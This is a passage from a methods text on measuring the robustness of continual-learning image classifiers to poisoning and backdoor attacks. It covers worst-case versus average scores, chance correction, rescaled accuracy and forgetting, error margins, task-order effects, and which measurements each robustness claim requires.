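Y's 25 scores have a mean of 0.85 and a minimum of 0.40. Suppose X scores the same as before whichever task the attacker targets, except for one score of 0.65. Its mean is then 0.82 and its minimum 0.65. Y is still better by 0.03 on average, but X is better by 0.25 in the worst case. The mean is more useful if the attacker picks targets at random and the developer values all tasks equally. The developer needs the minimum if the attacker can find the weakest task.

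The off-diagonal scores matter because the attacked task doesn't always lose the most accuracy. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred one class of task 3, LwF lost more than twice as much accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 as on task 3.

A poisoning attack needs one training run per row, so this table takes five runs for each seed. It covers only one attack, one poisoned task per target, and one testing time. If the attacker can also choose which task to poison, the table could need up to 25 rows, and the lowest score might be in a row that nobody has tested.

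Published claims sometimes cover more tasks than the experiments targeted. Umer and Polikar concluded in 2021 that an attacker could make the learner forget any task, but they had attacked only task 1. *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* claims that the decoy defence works without knowledge of the target task, and this claim also needs evidence from every target.

### Correcting for chance

Raw accuracy is hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of possible answers. Guessing is right 50% of the time in a balanced two-class task and 10% of the time in a ten-class one. The usual correction sets guessing to 0 and perfect accuracy to 1:

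corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Accuracy | Corrected, two classes | Corrected, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.33 |

Y's score of 0.40 on task 5 is well above chance if the task has ten classes, but below chance if it has two. A score below chance suggests that the attack pushes the model towards wrong answers rather than just erasing what it had learned.

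The number of classes in the formula is the number the model chooses among. This depends on the setting, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*. In the CIFAR-10 sequence, chance accuracy stays at 50% with task labels but falls to 10% by the fifth task without them.

Correcting for chance can change which task looks worst. A score of 0.50 on a ten-class task is lower than 0.60 on a two-class task, but after correction it is higher (0.44 against 0.20). The correction cannot change which of two defences is better on the same task. It doesn't change recovery either, because chance cancels out of the ratio.

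The correction assumes that a model without knowledge spreads its guesses evenly, but class-incremental learners often favour recent classes. A model that always predicts one of the two newest classes scores zero on every older task, with or without an attack.

### Rescaled accuracy and forgetting

As the number of classes grows, random guessing becomes less accurate, and this drop can look like forgetting. Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, showed this with a classifier that learns nothing and guesses at random. Over five two-class tasks, its accuracy on task 1 falls from 50% to 10%, which counts as 40 points of forgetting, but its mean forgetting over the first four tasks is 16 points.

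They proposed rescaling average accuracy by the number of classes:

rescaled accuracy(k) = (classes learned by task k / classes in the whole sequence) × A(k)

The clean and attacked runs below are made up. Each task has two classes.

| | Average accuracy after task 2 | Average accuracy after task 5 | Rescaled after task 2 | Rescaled after task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
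| Clean run | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Attacked run | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Average accuracy falls in all three rows. Rescaled accuracy rises in the clean run, because the model is still gaining knowledge, and stays flat in the attacked run. Accuracy multiplied by the number of classes also rises in the clean run, from about 3.2 classes' worth of correct answers to 6, and stays at 2 in the attacked run.

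Michel and colleagues found similar differences without an attack. They divided Tiny ImageNet into 100 two-class tasks, and average accuracy fell for every method. Rescaled accuracy levelled off around task 25 for GDumb, which retrains on stored images, and around task 65 for experience replay.

For forgetting, they use a different factor:

rescaled forgetting(k) = F(k) × [(H_K − 1)(k − 1)] / [(H_k − 1)(K − 1)]

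Here F(k) is mean forgetting after task k, K is the number of tasks, and H_k is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. With five tasks, the factor is 0.64 after task 2, 0.77 after task 3, 0.89 after task 4 and 1 after task 5. A mean forgetting of 30 points therefore becomes about 19 points after task 2 and stays at 30 after task 5. The random classifier's rescaled forgetting is 16 points at every stage.

Both factors equal 1 after the last task, so rescaling leaves final scores unchanged, and most robustness results are final scores. At any one stage, rescaling also multiplies the clean and attacked scores by the same factor, so the share of accuracy lost to the attack stays the same. The forgetting formula assumes that every task has the same number of classes, so it doesn't apply to sequences such as Pawlak and colleagues' CIFAR-100 split. Both measures account only for how hard it is to guess the right class,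 so ten breeds of dog would count the same as ten unrelated objects.

### Test images, seeds and task orders

Even a complete table of targets and tasks contains estimates. A finite test set gives each accuracy p a margin of error:

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of test images. A two-class CIFAR-10 task has 2,000, so an accuracy of 90% has a margin of about 1.3 points and an accuracy of 40% has one of about 2.1. Michel and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet sequence spreads 10,000 test images over 100 tasks. With 100 images per task, the margin at 90% is 5.9 points.

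The lowest score in a table is biased downward as an estimate of the true accuracy in that cell. If the true accuracy were 0.90 in all 25 cells, with 2,000 images and independent errors in each, the lowest measured score would be about 0.887 on average. An evaluator can check the worst case by retraining with new seeds on that target and reporting the new result.

These margins describe one trained model. Training again with another seed gives a different model, and the spread between seeds is often larger than the sampling error. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of three points, the 95% margin is about 3.7 points for an average of five seeds and about 7.5 points for an average of three. With three seeds, Y's five-point lead over X in the first table could easily be due to chance.

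Task order adds further variation:

total variance = average variance between runs in the same order + variance between the averages of different orders

Repeating one task order with many seeds measures only how much the results vary with the seed. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, separated this variation from the effect of task order by comparing a shuffled sequence with a control run that showed how much a new seed changed the results.

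Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, tested how task order affects models that predict where road users will move. They trained four methods on four types of road layout in all 24 possible orders, three times each. Task order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on newly learned tasks, and nearly all of that effect came from which task was first. The smallest task had about a tenth as much data as the next smallest. When it came first, the average error just after learning it was 21.5 metres, compared with 1.0 to 2.8 metres for the other three starting tasks. When they left out the first stage, order mattered about as much as differences between repeated runs.

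They also found two task orders, identical except for the last two tasks, under which the four methods ranked in exactly opposite ways by average error on newly learned tasks. The differences arose mainly on the first task, which both orders shared, and came from variation between runs. An evaluator with one run per order could have mistaken this variation for an effect of task order.

A few random orders can also miss the worst case. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divided six CIFAR-100 classes into three tasks, tested all 90 possible orders, and compared the true range of final accuracy with the range from three random orders. DER here is a method that expands the network for new tasks.

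| Method | Lowest, all 90 orders (%) | Lowest, three random orders (%) | Highest, all 90 orders (%) | Highest, three random orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50 | 26.17 | 39.00 | 27.50 |
| DER | 16.83 | 24.17 | 45.50 | 34.17 |

EWC has a better worst case than DER across the three random orders, but a worse one across all 90. This reversal matters less after correcting for chance, because guessing among six classes would score 16.7%. In its worst order, DER did no better than guessing, and EWC did worse than guessing in its own worst order.

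Testing every order is impossible for longer sequences, since 100 classes can be divided into ten ordered tasks of equal size in about 10⁹² ways. Lai and colleagues suggest testing one random order and two chosen by how similar the classes in neighbouring tasks are, one that should be easy and one that should be hard. This method found EWC's true minimum of 12.50% but put DER's at 26.35%, further from the true minimum than the random orders did. It also selects orders by how hard they are without an attack, and the hardest of those may not be the ones in which an attack does most harm.

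The effect of task order depends on the method and the data. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) reports that final performance varied by 2% to 22% over 50 random sequences per domain. Averages can also understate this effect. In *Task Formulation Matters When Learning Continually* (2022), a study of models that answer questions about images, the standard deviation across orders for some types of question was up to 30 times that of the overall score.

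None of these studies of task order included an attack. Attacked accuracy may vary more or less across task orders than clean accuracy does, so evaluators need matched clean and attacked runs in each order. They should also record each task's classes and position, because "task 1" means different classes in different orders.

### When a single-task score is the right one

Some claims concern only one task. If a developer uses the model only for task 1 and knows that the attacker can reach only that task, X is the better defence in the first example. Its losses on tasks 4 and 5 don't matter to that developer.

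One target is also enough to show that a learner is vulnerable, because an attack that reliably ruins performance on task 1 disproves the claim that the learner is robust to attacks on every task. A defence that works on task 1 may still fail to protect other tasks. Testing a single target is therefore more reasonable in a paper that presents an attack than in one that presents a general defence.

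A single task's score can also show harm that an average understates. In Pawlak and colleagues' replay experiment on CIFAR-10, blurring both classes of task 3 cut final accuracy on that task from 74.8% to 0.0%. Average accuracy over all five tasks fell only from 79.1% to 64.6%, which might look like moderate damage to every task.

An average score can completely hide harm to one task when other tasks improve. The same blur cut EWC's accuracy on task 3 from 20.0% to 4.2%, but its average rose slightly because of gains averaging 3.4 points on tasks 1 and 2 and 5.5 points on tasks 4 and 5.

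### Matching measurements to claims

All the measurements below should come with the setting, the number of test images, and the spread over seeds.

| Claim | Measurements needed |
|---|---|
| The attack damages one task | Accuracy on that task in matched clean and attacked runs, with the chance level |
| The attack spares the other tasks | Accuracy on every task in both runs; for a backdoor, with and without the trigger |
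| A backdoor survives later training | ASR on the same task after every stage, with an unpoisoned model as the baseline |
| A defence protects a known target | All four combinations of attack and defence, tested on that task |
| A defence improves the learner overall | The same four runs, with the accuracy on every task as well as the mean |
| The learner is robust whichever task the attacker targets | A table of every target against every tested task, with its minimum and a repeat of the worst case |
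| The learner resists test-time perturbations | Clean and robust accuracy on every task, the budget, and several kinds of attack in case misleading gradients weaken one |
| One method is more robust than another | The same attacks, targets, seeds and task orders for both methods |
| The result holds in any task order | Matched clean and attacked runs in several orders, including ones likely to be hard, with variation between orders reported separately from variation between seeds |
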